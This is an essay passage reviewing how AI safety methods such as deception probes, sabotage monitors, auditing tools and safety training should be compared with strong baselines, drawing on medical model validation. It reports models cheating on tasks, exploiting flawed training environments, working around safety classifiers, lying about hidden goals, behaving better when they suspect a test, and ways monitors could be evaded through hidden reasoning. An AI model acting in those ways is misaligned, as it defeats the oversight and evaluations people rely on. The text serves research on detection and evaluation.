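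*Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (Parrack et al., 2025) measured how much a text-reading monitor improves when it is also given a probe's output, and found small but encouraging gains.

In July 2026, 19 teams competed to build the best lie detector for language models. The *aletheia retrospective* describes the entry from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. One track allowed only text, which a small language model could read and judge. The other also allowed the suspect model's activations and output probabilities. The table gives average AUCs over two datasets and three model families.

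| Detector | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Organisers' best probe | 0.644 |
| Organisers' text judge | 0.758 |
| EleutherAI's text method | 0.926 |
| EleutherAI's text method plus model internals | 0.945 |

In the text method, the judge first answered the question without seeing the suspect's answer. It then listed the factual claims in the suspect's answer. Finally, it chose twice between "honest" and "deceptive", with the order of the options swapped the second time.

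If EleutherAI had compared its full detector only with the organisers' judge, the lead would have been 0.187, but the lead over its own text method was 0.019. The team that overtook EleutherAI on the last day had a similar gap, scoring about 0.97 using model internals and 0.95 using text alone.

Even the small remaining gain cannot be credited to a probe alone, because EleutherAI also asked the suspect model whether its answer had been honest and used the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". The team used its probe only when the conversation involved tools and contained no checkable claims. Probes did poorly on unfamiliar data, and each of the five linear probes EleutherAI tested ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies on at least one new dataset. This agrees with Natarajan and colleagues' finding that different kinds of deception need different probes.

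### Probes for sabotage

The best recent result for probes comes from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained probes on about 153,000 conversations, half of which contained a statement the model had reason to believe was false. They tested the probes on AI agents doing software tasks. In some runs, they also told the agent to pursue a hidden side task. After each step, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's score for the answer "No" with its score for "Yes".

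On the SHADE-Arena tasks, the best probe had an AUC of 0.987 and the best text monitor 0.977. On the BashArena tasks, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. These tiny leads understate the practical difference. With false alarms on 1% of harmless steps, the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model from Alibaba, flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began than the main text monitor did.

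The text monitors may have been weaker than necessary. They saw the agent's actions but not its written reasoning, which Hollinsworth and colleagues left out because they expect future models to reveal less in their reasoning. Some commercial models also blocked many of the monitoring requests, so their scores are a poor measure of how well they can spot sabotage.

The probes may also have had an advantage because the researchers tested four designs and compared the best one for each agent with the monitors. The confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the 700 runs on SHADE-Arena as independent even though the runs came from only 14 scenarios. By AUC, the probes beat the monitors on only two of the three largest agents.

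More complex probes had a clear advantage on one agent, Kimi K3, an open model from Moonshot AI. Two designs that combine information across many tokens and layers scored 0.98 on it, while an ensemble of linear probes scored 0.89. On the other larger models, all four designs scored within 0.05 of each other. Performance was still rising when the researchers used all their training data, which fits the medical evidence that flexible models need many examples before they outperform simpler ones.

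Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested a probe on two models that both deny having the same hidden goal, although only one is lying. Because the denials use the same words, a detector that reads only text can do no better than guess. The probe separated the two models with an AUC of 0.995.

A simple baseline did about as well as a trained probe on this kind of lie. The researchers asked each model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities of the two answers. Across eight models with hidden goals, this baseline had a median AUC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for their most complex probe. The activations and output probabilities contained information that the text lacked, but extracting it did not usually require a trained probe. But on sabotage, the best probe caught more cases than the baseline did at the 1% false-alarm rate.

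### Searching for hidden behaviour

An auditor often does not know what to look for. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and trained them to deny it when asked. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses about its behaviour each time. The researchers counted a run as a success if any guess was right.

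With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% using only text. Another language model writes a varied set of opening passages, and the suspect model continues them. Tools that read or change activations did worse than the best text tools. They helped on some models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, where average success rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model, and steering the suspect model towards honesty cut success to 22.3%.

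This comparison was not entirely equal. When the agent had to write the passages itself, the text tools succeeded in only about 35% of runs, no more than ordinary chat. The whole gain came from the help of a second language model, which took extra effort. Three of the five activation tools, including the sparse autoencoder, examined the model's responses to only 50 general prompts. They might have done better with prompts as varied as those the text tools received.

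Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools uncovered useful evidence when tested alone but did not help the agent. The agent sometimes ignored the evidence or failed to draw the right conclusion from it, so a good detection score does not guarantee a better audit.

### Training that works only on the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) compared ways of training older versions of Anthropic's Claude to behave well. One test put the model in fictional dilemmas where it could misbehave. Training it directly on similar cases improved its score on that test but not on separate audits. Other training carried over better. Teaching the model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, and training it on documents about Anthropic's principles and on stories of AIs behaving well also helped.

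The difference resembles that between internal and external validation in medicine. Internal validation tests a model on patients held back from the same source as the training data. A model can pass it and still do poorly elsewhere, as the Mayo model did. Training directly on dilemmas and then testing on similar ones is a form of internal validation, even if no test case appears in the training data. The audits are closer to external validation.

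The same test score can therefore mean different things for two training methods. The model trained on dilemmas similar to the test may have a low rate of misbehaviour only because it learned to handle that type of case. A low rate is better evidence of a general change in the model trained to give advice, because the test was unlike its training.

The comparison with medicine is inexact because external validation usually measures the same outcome in new patients, whereas an audit may test for other kinds of misbehaviour. A method can fail an audit because its effect is fragile or because it was never meant to change the behaviour being tested. Testing the same behaviour in several unfamiliar settings would distinguish between these explanations.

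### Safety scores that follow capability

A benchmark can make a safety method look effective. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) scored dozens of language models on tests of general capability and combined the results into one number per model. They found that scores on many safety benchmarks closely followed that number, so developers could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety.

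The right baseline for such a benchmark is an equally capable model without the safety method. Suppose a company releases a larger model with new safety training, and it scores 80 where the company's previous model scored 70. If other models of that size without the training also score about 80, the training may have added nothing.

A safety benchmark that correlates strongly with capability can still be useful, because more capable models may be safer in some respects. For example, a model that knows more will make fewer false statements by mistake. But the score cannot then show whether a particular safety method worked. Ren and colleagues measured these correlations on models from 2024 or earlier, so each benchmark needs to be checked again on current models.

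The 2026 lie-detection contest had a related problem. The organisers' simple judge averaged an AUC of 0.961 on one of the two datasets but only 0.556 on the other. EleutherAI notes that many of the lies were false factual claims, which a judge with the relevant knowledge can catch. In the first week, one team reached 90% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers), while EleutherAI reached 71%. The organisers later disqualified the higher-scoring team for using a stronger judge than the rules allowed. The two methods may have differed in other ways, but the episode suggests that the test partly measured the judge's factual knowledge.

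A model's capability can also change which method works best. In AxBench, prompting's average score rose from about 0.71 on the smaller Gemma model to 1.07 on the larger one, while the difference method stayed at 0.24 and the sparse autoencoder at about 0.17. A steering method that nearly matches prompting on a small model may therefore perform much worse than prompting on a large one.

### Which claims held up?

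Claims held up best when the original study compared the method with a strong alternative and tested it on unfamiliar data. The sabotage probes, for example, were compared with capable text monitors on tasks unlike the probes' training conversations. Claims shrank when a method's lead depended on a crude judge, scores copied from other concepts, or a test that resembled the training. Access to extra information also helped some methods, as with the two identical denials, but it was not enough by itself, since most of the activation tools in AuditBench had such access and still added little.

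The claims have not all faced the same scrutiny. Other researchers have been challenging AxBench since early 2025. The sabotage probes date from October 2026 and have so far held up mainly in comparisons that their own developers chose.

These cases are also not a systematic sample. They are prominent comparisons, and some drew attention because a simple method won unexpectedly, so they cannot show what share of safety methods would keep their advantage against a stronger baseline. To estimate that share, researchers could follow McGreivy and Hakim's approach to fluid flow by collecting every paper that makes a certain kind of claim, grading its baseline, and rerunning a random selection with stronger baselines.

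## What is harder about testing a safety method than a medical model?

Safety researchers often cannot tell what a model intended. The model may behave differently in a test than in real use, its developer may replace it within months, and the behaviour researchers want to catch may be extremely rare. Most of these differences make strong baselines even more important than they are in medicine. But even a comparison that treats both safety methods equally can favour the worse one.

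### Labels that nobody can check

To score a medical model, a researcher has to know which patients had the outcome. Death is easy to establish. Hypertension is less clear, and the Australian study inferred it from prescriptions, but a doctor could settle a doubtful case by measuring the patient's blood pressure. Testing a deception detector requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that the field does not yet have them.

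Strategic deception means trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. One obstacle to testing for it is that a reflex can look the same from outside. An opossum that plays dead fools predators by instinct, while a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will believe. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum. In a less obvious case, a model that summarised loan applications was rewarded for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which could be a plan to fool the monitor or just a habit that training rewarded.

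Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a model is trying to deceive. Researchers often get a model to deceive by putting it in a fictional scene. In one test from the honesty benchmark MASK, the model plays a Secret Service agent who guards classified documents under the White House and has reason to hide a security breach from the US president. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro told the president that all was well, which MASK would count as dishonest, but it wrote the answer like a passage from a novel, including a description of the agent's posture. When Smith and colleagues asked the model who would be likely to send such prompts, it very often guessed an AI researcher, which it seldom did for prompts from real users. The model may have been playing a part, like an actor who says false things on stage without trying to deceive the audience.

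A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and found it very hard to get a different answer about its identity. With the MASK prompts, telling the model that it could stop role-playing was nearly always enough to change its answer. They conclude that the Qwen prompt probably changed the model's belief about its identity, in which case its answer was mistaken rather than deceptive.

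They consider five ways around these problems, and find each useful but incomplete:

- **Detect known falsehoods instead of deception.** Researchers still need to know what the model believes, and to decide whether fiction counts as false.
- **Take labels from the model's written reasoning.** Deception that the model never writes about would be labelled honest, so a detector could score well just by recognising talk of deception.
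- **Train a known belief into the model.** Researchers then have to check whether the model really holds it.
- **Study real tasks.** An agent's actions can contradict its words, but there are also more innocent explanations for what it does.
- **Train on simple cases and hope the detector generalises.** It might, but nobody can confirm this without examples of strategic deception.

Biologists face a similar problem with animals, but they have a fair idea of what an animal wants, such as food or safety, and can infer its beliefs from what it does. A language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain. Smith and colleagues still think strategic deception can be identified in principle, and are most hopeful about agents, whose actions provide more evidence than conversation does.

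Random errors in the labels pull all AUCs towards 0.5 and shrink the gap between methods. If a fifth of the examples labelled deceptive are really honest, and the errors are unrelated to the detectors' scores, true AUCs of 0.90 and 0.85 become 0.82 and 0.78. Systematic errors can reverse the ranking. Suppose that 80 of 100 examples labelled deceptive are role-play and 20 are real deception. One detector responds to the style of fiction, so its AUC is 0.95 on the role-play and 0.50 on the real deception. Another has an AUC of 0.50 on the role-play and 0.95 on the real deception. The first would score 0.86 overall and the second 0.59, although only the second can detect real deception.

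Equal tuning and a large evaluation set would not prevent this. The five items in the 2019 medical review assume that the recorded outcome is correct, so a comparison of deception detectors could satisfy all five and still rank the wrong detector first. The problem is much smaller for methods that aim to change or detect visible behaviour, because it is usually clear whether an agent deleted a file or a model explained how to build a weapon. The medical lesson applies to these methods almost unchanged.

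### Models that notice the test

Recent language models often suspect that they are being tested and may act differently when they do, whereas a lung nodule looks the same on a scan whether or not a researcher is using it to test a formula. Anthropic looked for this in its model Mythos 5.2 with tools that read the model's activations, and had a judge rate each transcript from an automated audit. cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) reports that in 43% of the transcripts, the judge found that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. For three earlier models the figure was 32% to 36%. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, so a reader cannot tell whether the audit makes the model look safer than it is.

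A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), models worked on a task that offered an obvious way to cheat. Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when it was told at the start of the prompt that the task was part of a benchmark. The same sentence made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days and used one task, and its author calls the results very tentative.

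peralice also ran tasks designed to tempt models into cheating. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and the next-best model, Opus 5.5, in about 30%. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with an unintended flaw, and peralice suspects that the two models exploit weak grading about equally often. If so, most of the apparent improvement came from Fable 5.2 recognising the traps.

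A model's suspicion that it is being tested can distort a comparison between training methods. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it suspects nothing and in 1% when it suspects a test, and that it suspects a test 30% of the time. Its measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 1%, or 7.3%. Now suppose a new training method only makes the model suspect a test 60% of the time. The measured rate falls to 4.6%. The method seems to prevent more than a third of the misbehaviour, but a user whose requests arouse no suspicion would see as much of it as before.

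The distortion is probably smaller when researchers compare two detectors on the same transcripts, because the behaviour is the same for both. Their scores may still poorly predict how well they work in real use if the model misbehaves differently there. A fair comparison of training methods, however, also requires that the models suspect a test equally often, which is hard to measure. Anthropic noted in June 2026 that Mythos 5 did not always put its awareness of being tested into words, so reading the model's output would miss some cases.

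### Results that go out of date

Language models change much faster than medical models. Anthropic published its report on Mythos 5 in June 2026 and its report on Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* followed on 9 November. Medical models also become less accurate as patients and treatments change, and they can fail to carry over to new populations. The Mayo formula did much worse in a Chinese population than in the American one it came from. But that formula dates from 1997, and researchers were still testing it in 2025.

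A probe reads the activations of one particular model, so researchers normally have to retrain it for the next model. They can therefore validate only a procedure for building probes for the long term, and a procedure that works on one model may fail on another. Baselines such as a written instruction or a text monitor need no retraining, and may improve when a more capable model runs them. A baseline can therefore overtake a method that beat it a few months earlier. In AxBench, prompting's lead over steering was wider on the larger model.

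The tests can also become outdated. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that the company had used older models to look for ways to cheat in the simulated computers on which it trains models to use software. The older models were not capable enough to find some of them, but Mythos 5.1 found them during training. An audit then showed that about half of these environments rewarded cheating or left room for it, and the company removed those from future training until it could fix them. Smith and colleagues similarly warn that in deception tests, a prompt that makes one model lie may make another refuse or confess.

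Even general findings can become outdated quickly. Four days before Fable 5.2's results came in, peralice published a post on how models often keep cheating when it is obvious that they are in a test. Researchers cannot safely extrapolate from older models either. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of its safety case that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

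AI researchers have one advantage, which is that they can repeat experiments quickly. To check a ten-year prediction from QRISK3, a doctor must wait ten years or use old records, and can't observe the same patient over the same decade twice. A researcher can run a language model on the same task a thousand times, change one sentence in the prompt, and have the results the same day. Results go out of date sooner, but they can also be updated faster if researchers publish their code and rerun the baseline along with the new method. A comparison that covers several models is also less likely to depend on the quirks of one.

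### A hundred bad actions in a million

In the 2019 review, the median share of patients with the outcome was 18%. Serious misbehaviour by AI agents is much rarer. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety classifiers or permission checks, but in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, or 100 in a million. (The true figure could be higher, since a monitor counts only what it notices.)

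Suppose agents take 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are bad. Detector A catches 90% of bad actions and raises false alarms on 1% of harmless ones. It therefore catches 90 bad actions and raises 9,999 false alarms, so only one alarm in 112 is correct. A medical model with the same two rates, used on 1,000 patients of whom 180 have the outcome, would catch 162 cases and raise about eight false alarms, so 95% of its alarms would be correct.

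Detector B catches only 60% of bad actions but has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. It catches 60 bad actions and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so one alarm in 18 is correct. Whether it is better than A depends on how much a false alarm costs compared with a missed bad action. Decision curve analysis, the method that only one of the 71 medical studies used, answers this with a quantity called net benefit. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* gives the formula as

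net benefit = [TP − FP × pₜ / (1 − pₜ)] / n

TP is the number of correct alarms, FP the number of false ones, and n the total number of cases. The threshold pₜ is the lowest risk at which acting is worthwhile. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives it from the gain P from treating a patient with the disease and the loss L from treating one without it. If the patient's risk is p, treatment is worthwhile when p × P is greater than (1 − p) × L. The two sides are equal at the threshold, so pₜ / (1 − pₜ) = L / P. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains that a threshold of 5% means an untreated disease is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. By the same reasoning, a threshold of 1% means that missing a bad action is 99 times as bad as checking a harmless one.

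At that threshold, detector A's 9,999 false alarms cancel out 9,999/99, or 101, correct ones. Its net benefit is 90 − 101 = −11 per million actions. Having no detector gives a net benefit of zero, so A is worse than no detector. Detector B's false alarms cancel out only about 10 correct ones, which leaves a net benefit of 50. The table gives the net benefit per million actions at other thresholds.

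| Threshold | A missed bad action is as bad as | Detector A | Detector B | Check everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 false alarms | 80 | 59 | −901 |
| 1% | 99 false alarms | −11 | 50 | −10,000 |
| 10% | 9 false alarms | −1,021 | −51 | −111,000 |

A detector is better than nothing only if the share of its alarms that are correct exceeds the threshold. That share is 0.9% for A and 5.7% for B, so the choice between them depends on what happens after an alarm. If an engineer has to spend an hour on each one, B may be the only detector worth having. If another program can check alarms for a fraction of a cent, the threshold is far lower and A is better because it catches more.

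In the 1% case, the worse detector has the higher AUC. If each detector gives only an alarm or no alarm, and ties count as half, A has an AUC of 0.945 and B has 0.80. AUC is the average catch rate over all false-alarm rates from 0% to 100%, so the range below 0.1%, where a detector of rare events may have to operate, contributes at most 0.001 to the total. Two detectors could therefore have almost identical AUCs even if one caught nearly everything at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and the other caught almost nothing. If A gives a score, it can run at a stricter cut-off and might then beat B, but its AUC does not show how many bad actions it would still catch. The falsification probe in AgentDecept, for example, had a high AUC but missed most of the bad runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

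The same problem occurs in medicine, though usually in a milder form. *Decision curve analysis* describes two models for predicting prostate cancer, with AUCs of 0.67 and 0.61. The model with the higher AUC was somewhat miscalibrated, so AUC and calibration did not show which model a doctor should use.

Calculating net benefit requires accurate inputs, which are difficult to get for rare events. At a threshold of 1%, detector A would break even if its false-alarm rate were 0.89% instead of 1%. A researcher who tests it on 1,000 harmless actions and sees ten false alarms can say only that the true rate is probably between 0.5% and 1.8%, so the detector could be either useful or harmful. The number of bad actions in real use is even less certain. If there were 1,000 in a million instead of 100, A's net benefit at the same threshold would be about 800.

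The formula also gives every bad action the same value. If all 100 belong to one attempt at sabotage, catching one early may stop it, and A's extra 30 catches may add little. If they are 100 separate attempts, each catch matters. Researchers who know how a detector will be used can count attempts instead of actions.

A small gain in AUC is weak evidence that a medical model will improve a doctor's decisions. When the events to be detected are rare, it is even weaker evidence that a detector will help an operator who needs very few false alarms.

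### Can a promising method lose?

A strict demand for strong baselines may also lead researchers to abandon methods that would eventually have worked. Logistic regression has had decades of refinement, and AI companies spend heavily on making models follow written instructions. A new way to read or change activations may be the work of a few people over a few months. If its first version loses to a baseline, the idea may be bad or may just need more development, and a single comparison isn't enough to tell which.

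In medicine, for example, neural networks did slightly worse than regression in the low-risk comparisons of the 2019 review, and they were least suited to small samples. Anyone who then stopped working on neural networks for small tabular datasets would have missed the pretrained ones, whose advantage over regression in Ebrahim's simulations was largest when there were few patients.

In AI safety, text monitors are today's baseline, but they may fail when they are needed most. They work well partly because current models need to write out their reasoning to carry out a complicated deception. Smith and colleagues describe three ways this could change: models may become able to do more reasoning without writing it out, they may hide it in a code, or developers may switch to designs that do not reason in words. Barez and colleagues likewise doubt that tests of behaviour can work on a model that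 only pretends to share its developers' aims. If text monitors stop working, a method that reads activations may be the only alternative, and it will not be ready if researchers dropped it years earlier because it scored 0.02 lower.

This is a good argument for continuing the research. Net benefit supports it too, because how likely a method must be to work depends on the decision being made. If a method that works would be worth 19 times what a failed project costs, a 5% chance of success is enough to justify funding it. An operator who wants to rely on the method to stop sabotage needs far more confidence that it works.

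But the argument does not justify a weak comparison. If a paper claims only that activations contain some information about deception, its method needs to beat chance and a suitable control, such as a probe trained on random labels. That claim can be right even if the method does worse than a text monitor. If a paper claims to have a better detector, the detector has to beat the best one available, however new the method is. If it claims that developers should use the detector to decide whether to release a model, it also needs evidence from realistic conditions. Smith and colleagues similarly argue that developers need evidence that a deception detector works before they respond to its alarms with costly steps, such as pausing deployment, though they accept that a simple detector might generalise.

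A claim that a method will win later also needs evidence, since the same claim could be made for any method. Researchers can often create the expected conditions today. In the sabotage-probe study, for instance, the text monitors could not see the agents' written reasoning. Such a test gives an early method a fair chance to show an advantage in the situation it is meant for. It can also count against the method if a simple baseline does as well, as asking the model directly did in the same study's test of hidden goals.

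Publishing a loss to a strong baseline also shows the people who continue the work how far the method has to improve. A win over a weak baseline hides that gap, and may draw money and effort away from other early methods that are closer to being useful.

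## What should reviewers require of a paper on a new safety method?

Reviewers should require more evidence for bigger claims. Researchers who are only exploring an idea should say how many versions they tried and run a final test on data they did not use for tuning. Those who claim a better method also need a fair comparison with a strong, simple baseline. Those who recommend the method for real use need error rates from realistic conditions. Medicine has tried checklists for similar problems, with mixed results.

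### Medicine's checklists

Collins and colleagues published the TRIPOD+AI checklist in April 2024 for researchers who write up a clinical prediction model. It has 27 main items, or 52 counting sub-items. Among other things, researchers have to justify the number of patients, describe how they tuned the model, and give confidence intervals. Collins and colleagues stress that the checklist is not a tool for judging quality. A team that compares an elaborate neural network with a crude regression can satisfy every item by describing both accurately.

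*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a separate tool for judging quality. It updates PROBAST, the checklist used for many risk-of-bias ratings in medical reviews, and has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. Moons and colleagues keep the two sets apart because a model, like a medical test, is made once but can be evaluated many times. A careful evaluation of a badly built model accurately gives it a low score.

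A weak baseline's score is often accurate, but the model is worse than it should be. None of the 34 questions covers whether two models were compared on equal terms. Moons and colleagues recommend a separate assessment for each model, so a reviewer who also assesses the baseline might notice that its developers had cut age into two categories. But if a random forest had a blood test result that the regression lacked, both models could pass. The five items from the 2019 review cover this, so anyone reviewing a comparison needs them as well.

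*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) offers a 32-item checklist for any science that uses a machine-learning model's performance as evidence. Unlike the two medical tools, it requires researchers to justify their choice of baselines. However, it excludes papers that aim to improve machine-learning methods, and most papers on safety methods have that aim. Kapoor and colleagues add that parts of the checklist could still help when a benchmark score influences how people use a method in practice, which may well happen in AI safety.

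| | Sample size | Validation | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Justify the size, separately for training and evaluation | Describe how the data, tuning and internal validation worked | Name the measures for comparing models, if relevant |
| PROBAST+AI | Judge whether the size was reasonable | Check for leakage, and check that cross-validation repeated every step of the model building | No question about fairness between models |
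| REFORMS | Report the size and how often the outcome occurred | Show that only training data shaped the model, and give evidence of external validity | Justify the choice of baselines |

### Comparisons by people with no stake in the winner

Inventors want their own method to win, even when they follow a checklist. Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster (2013), in *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences*, examined 55 papers that compared classification methods on real data. Forty-three introduced a new method, and none of these reported that it did worse than existing ones. The other 12 only compared existing methods, and five of those found no clear winner.

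This can happen without dishonesty. If a bug makes a rival method perform badly, researchers may accept the result, but they would look for the bug if their own method did badly. Selective publication adds to the problem. Boulesteix and colleagues imagine ten teams that have the same idea, which does not work. Eight get disappointing results and publish nothing. The other two publish good results, one obtained by luck and the other by adjusting the method to its data.

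Boulesteix and colleagues call for neutral comparison studies, whose main purpose is to compare methods and whose researchers are reasonably neutral and choose the methods, datasets and measures on rational grounds. They liken a paper on a new method to an early drug trial, which nobody would accept as a substitute for the large trials that follow.

True neutrality is rare. *Towards evidence-based computational statistics* points out that a neutral team should also have about equal experience with every method, which is very hard to achieve. It mentions one solution, in which experts on two rival methods wrote the comparison together. The 2026 lie-detection contest was similar in that each team tuned its own detector under the organisers' rules. Results that go against the researchers' own hopes, such as Kantamneni and colleagues' findings on sparse autoencoders, are also fairly credible.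 Even a neutral study may use too few datasets. The studies that Boulesteix and colleagues examined used a median of five, and with so few, a different selection could produce a different winner.

### Have checklists changed practice?

The evidence so far is discouraging for reporting and somewhat better for methods. *More than half of the TRIPOD items are inadequately reported* (Heus, Damen and colleagues) describes reporting before the first TRIPOD checklist came out in 2015. *TRIPOD statement* (Zamanipoor Najafabadi, Ramspek and colleagues, 2020) compares 32 papers from 2012 to 2014 with 38 from 2016 and 2017, all from seven leading medical journals. The average paper reported 74% of the required items before the checklist and 76% after it, with a confidence interval for the change of −4 to 7 percentage points.

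Reporting was no better in journals that required authors to follow the checklist. This is weak evidence against such requirements because Zamanipoor Najafabadi and colleagues classified journals by the rules in force when they wrote their article, and some of those rules may not have existed when the papers they assessed came out.

The methods themselves improved. The share of studies reporting calibration rose from 66% to 87%, and the share measuring clinical usefulness, for example by decision curve analysis, rose from 6% to 21%. The checklist may have contributed, but standards in the field could have been rising anyway.

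Singh (2025), in *Effect of TRIPOD+AI Guidelines on the Reporting Quality*, compared 522 abstracts on orthopaedic surgery from before and after the newer checklist was published. Confidence intervals appeared in 18.7% of abstracts from the 18 months before publication and 16.6% from the 18 months after. Only four of the 522 abstracts gave a study registration. The test came early, since many of the later studies must have been under way before the checklist existed. Singh also rated all the abstracts alone.

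Adherence figures from single medical topics vary too much to show a trend:

- *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* found an average of 34% in 53 studies.
- *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction* found an average of 60% in 28 studies.
- *Artificial Intelligence in bone Metastases* counted 20 of 55 studies (36%) as adherent, which is a different measure.

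In the COVID-19 review, regression studies scored 38% and machine-learning studies 28%, but the reviewers used the 2015 checklist for the regression studies and TRIPOD+AI for the machine-learning studies. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) proposes a common scoring system, which should make future figures easier to compare.

A larger change came after NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, introduced a checklist in 2019 that recommended sharing code and data but did not require it. Kapoor and colleagues report that the share of submitted papers with the code and data needed to reproduce their results rose from about half in 2018 to over 75% after the checklist. Again, the checklist may not have been the only cause. But anyone can see immediately whether a paper comes with code, while even an expert needs time to notice that a description of tuning is incomplete. Demands that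 reviewers can check quickly may therefore work better.

### What exists for AI safety

AI safety has useful advice on parts of the problem, such as Miller's guide to error bars. In the broadest review of the field's tests, Yu and colleagues examined 210 safety benchmarks. They found that 81% test only for known risks defined in advance, and only 34% state which risks they leave out. Thirty-six benchmarks distinguish between more and less severe harm, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale.

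Yu and colleagues make ten recommendations. One is to combine a model's refusal rate with how common each kind of request is in real use:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

In the paper's example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content, so it complied with sexual requests about seven times as often. But self-harm came up in 0.05% of real requests and sexual content in 5.93%. The formula predicts that the model would comply with about 11 self-harm requests and 9,000 sexual ones per million requests of all kinds, a ratio of about 800. The paper gives about 1,200 for sexual content, which does not match its own inputs. The formula assumes that the test requests resemble real ones, and it does not account for how harmful each answer is.

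For sparse autoencoders, Lamsiyah and colleagues match the strength of evidence to the type of claim. The table shortens their version.

| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of a feature is right | Selected examples that activate it | It predicts activation on new examples | It also passes tests with difficult counterexamples and similar features |
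| A feature predicts something | A correlation in the training data | It does well on held-out data against a relevant baseline | It generalises and is well calibrated, with equal supervision and checks for leakage |
| A feature is part of a mechanism | Behaviour changes, without proper controls | A targeted edit has the predicted effect | Tests also rule out reconstruction errors and other pathways |
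| A feature can control behaviour | A few selected successes | It beats a baseline, with side effects measured | The baselines are matched, and the effect is robust and lasting |

The row on mechanisms shows why a successful edit is not enough. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that worked even though the explanation behind it was wrong. It changed the model's answer by sending a signal through a route that the model did not normally use.

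This scheme would work nearly as well for probes and steering vectors as for sparse autoencoders. It has no row for training methods, and it doesn't specify how many seeds, examples or tuning runs are enough.

### Eight demands

The requirements below are a proposal. No journal or conference has adopted them, and nobody has tested whether they would improve papers. Each addresses a failure that has already occurred or can be expected from simple statistics.

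| Demand | Why it matters | Required for |
|---|---|---|
| A final test on data that played no part in tuning or selection | Choosing deception probes by their score on the test datasets gave a gain of 0.108, against 0.032 with separate validation data | Every paper |
| A count of the variants tried | The best of ten equally good probes can look 0.07 better than it is | Every paper |
| The simplest plausible baseline | In AxBench, a regression on word counts detected concepts almost as well as a probe | Every paper, though an exploratory method need not win |
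| Equal tuning and inputs | Sparse probes won on 19.6% of datasets when only they could use the whole text, and on 8.7% when the baselines could too | A claim to be better |
| A paired confidence interval for the lead | PaperCritic's lead of 5.8 points over a much larger model could be chance | A claim to be better |
| Several splits and seeds | After the same harmless fine-tuning, a model fulfilled 73% of unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another | A claim to be better |
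| Data from another source | Each of EleutherAI's five linear probes ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies on at least one new dataset | A recommendation for real use |
| Error rates at the intended threshold | A probe with an AUC of 0.979 caught only 18.9% of bad runs at a false-alarm rate of 1% | A recommendation for real use |

An exploratory method has to beat only chance and a suitable control, but the paper should still report how a simple baseline performed. The paper does not need thousands of examples or a second source of data.

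A paper can soundly claim a better method with data from only one source, as long as it states that source in the claim. "Our probe beats a text monitor on SHADE-Arena" is a narrower claim than "our probe beats text monitors" and needs less evidence.

A paper that recommends a method for real use has to meet all eight demands. It should also describe what happens after an alarm, since a detector's net benefit depends on how much harm false alarms cause. For steering and training methods, the equivalent of a false alarm is damage to ordinary behaviour, such as refusing harmless requests. Researchers should measure this damage alongside the intended effect.

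Reviewers have to relax some requirements. If one training run of a large model costs millions of dollars, nobody will repeat it with five seeds. The authors could instead train a smaller model with several seeds to see how much the results vary, although the larger model's results may vary more or less. If they can't do that either, they should present the result as a single case.

Following the list can't correct wrong labels or show how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect it is being tested.

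### An invented paper

Suppose a paper proposes a small neural network that reads a coding agent's activations and detects when the agent secretly deletes a failing test. The authors collect 50 runs with a deletion and 50 without, all from one agent on one software project. They train 20 versions of the detector on other runs, score them all on these 100, and report the best AUC, 0.91. Their baseline, a language model that reads the agent's final message, has an AUC of 0.86. They conclude that developers should use the detector to stop agents automatically.

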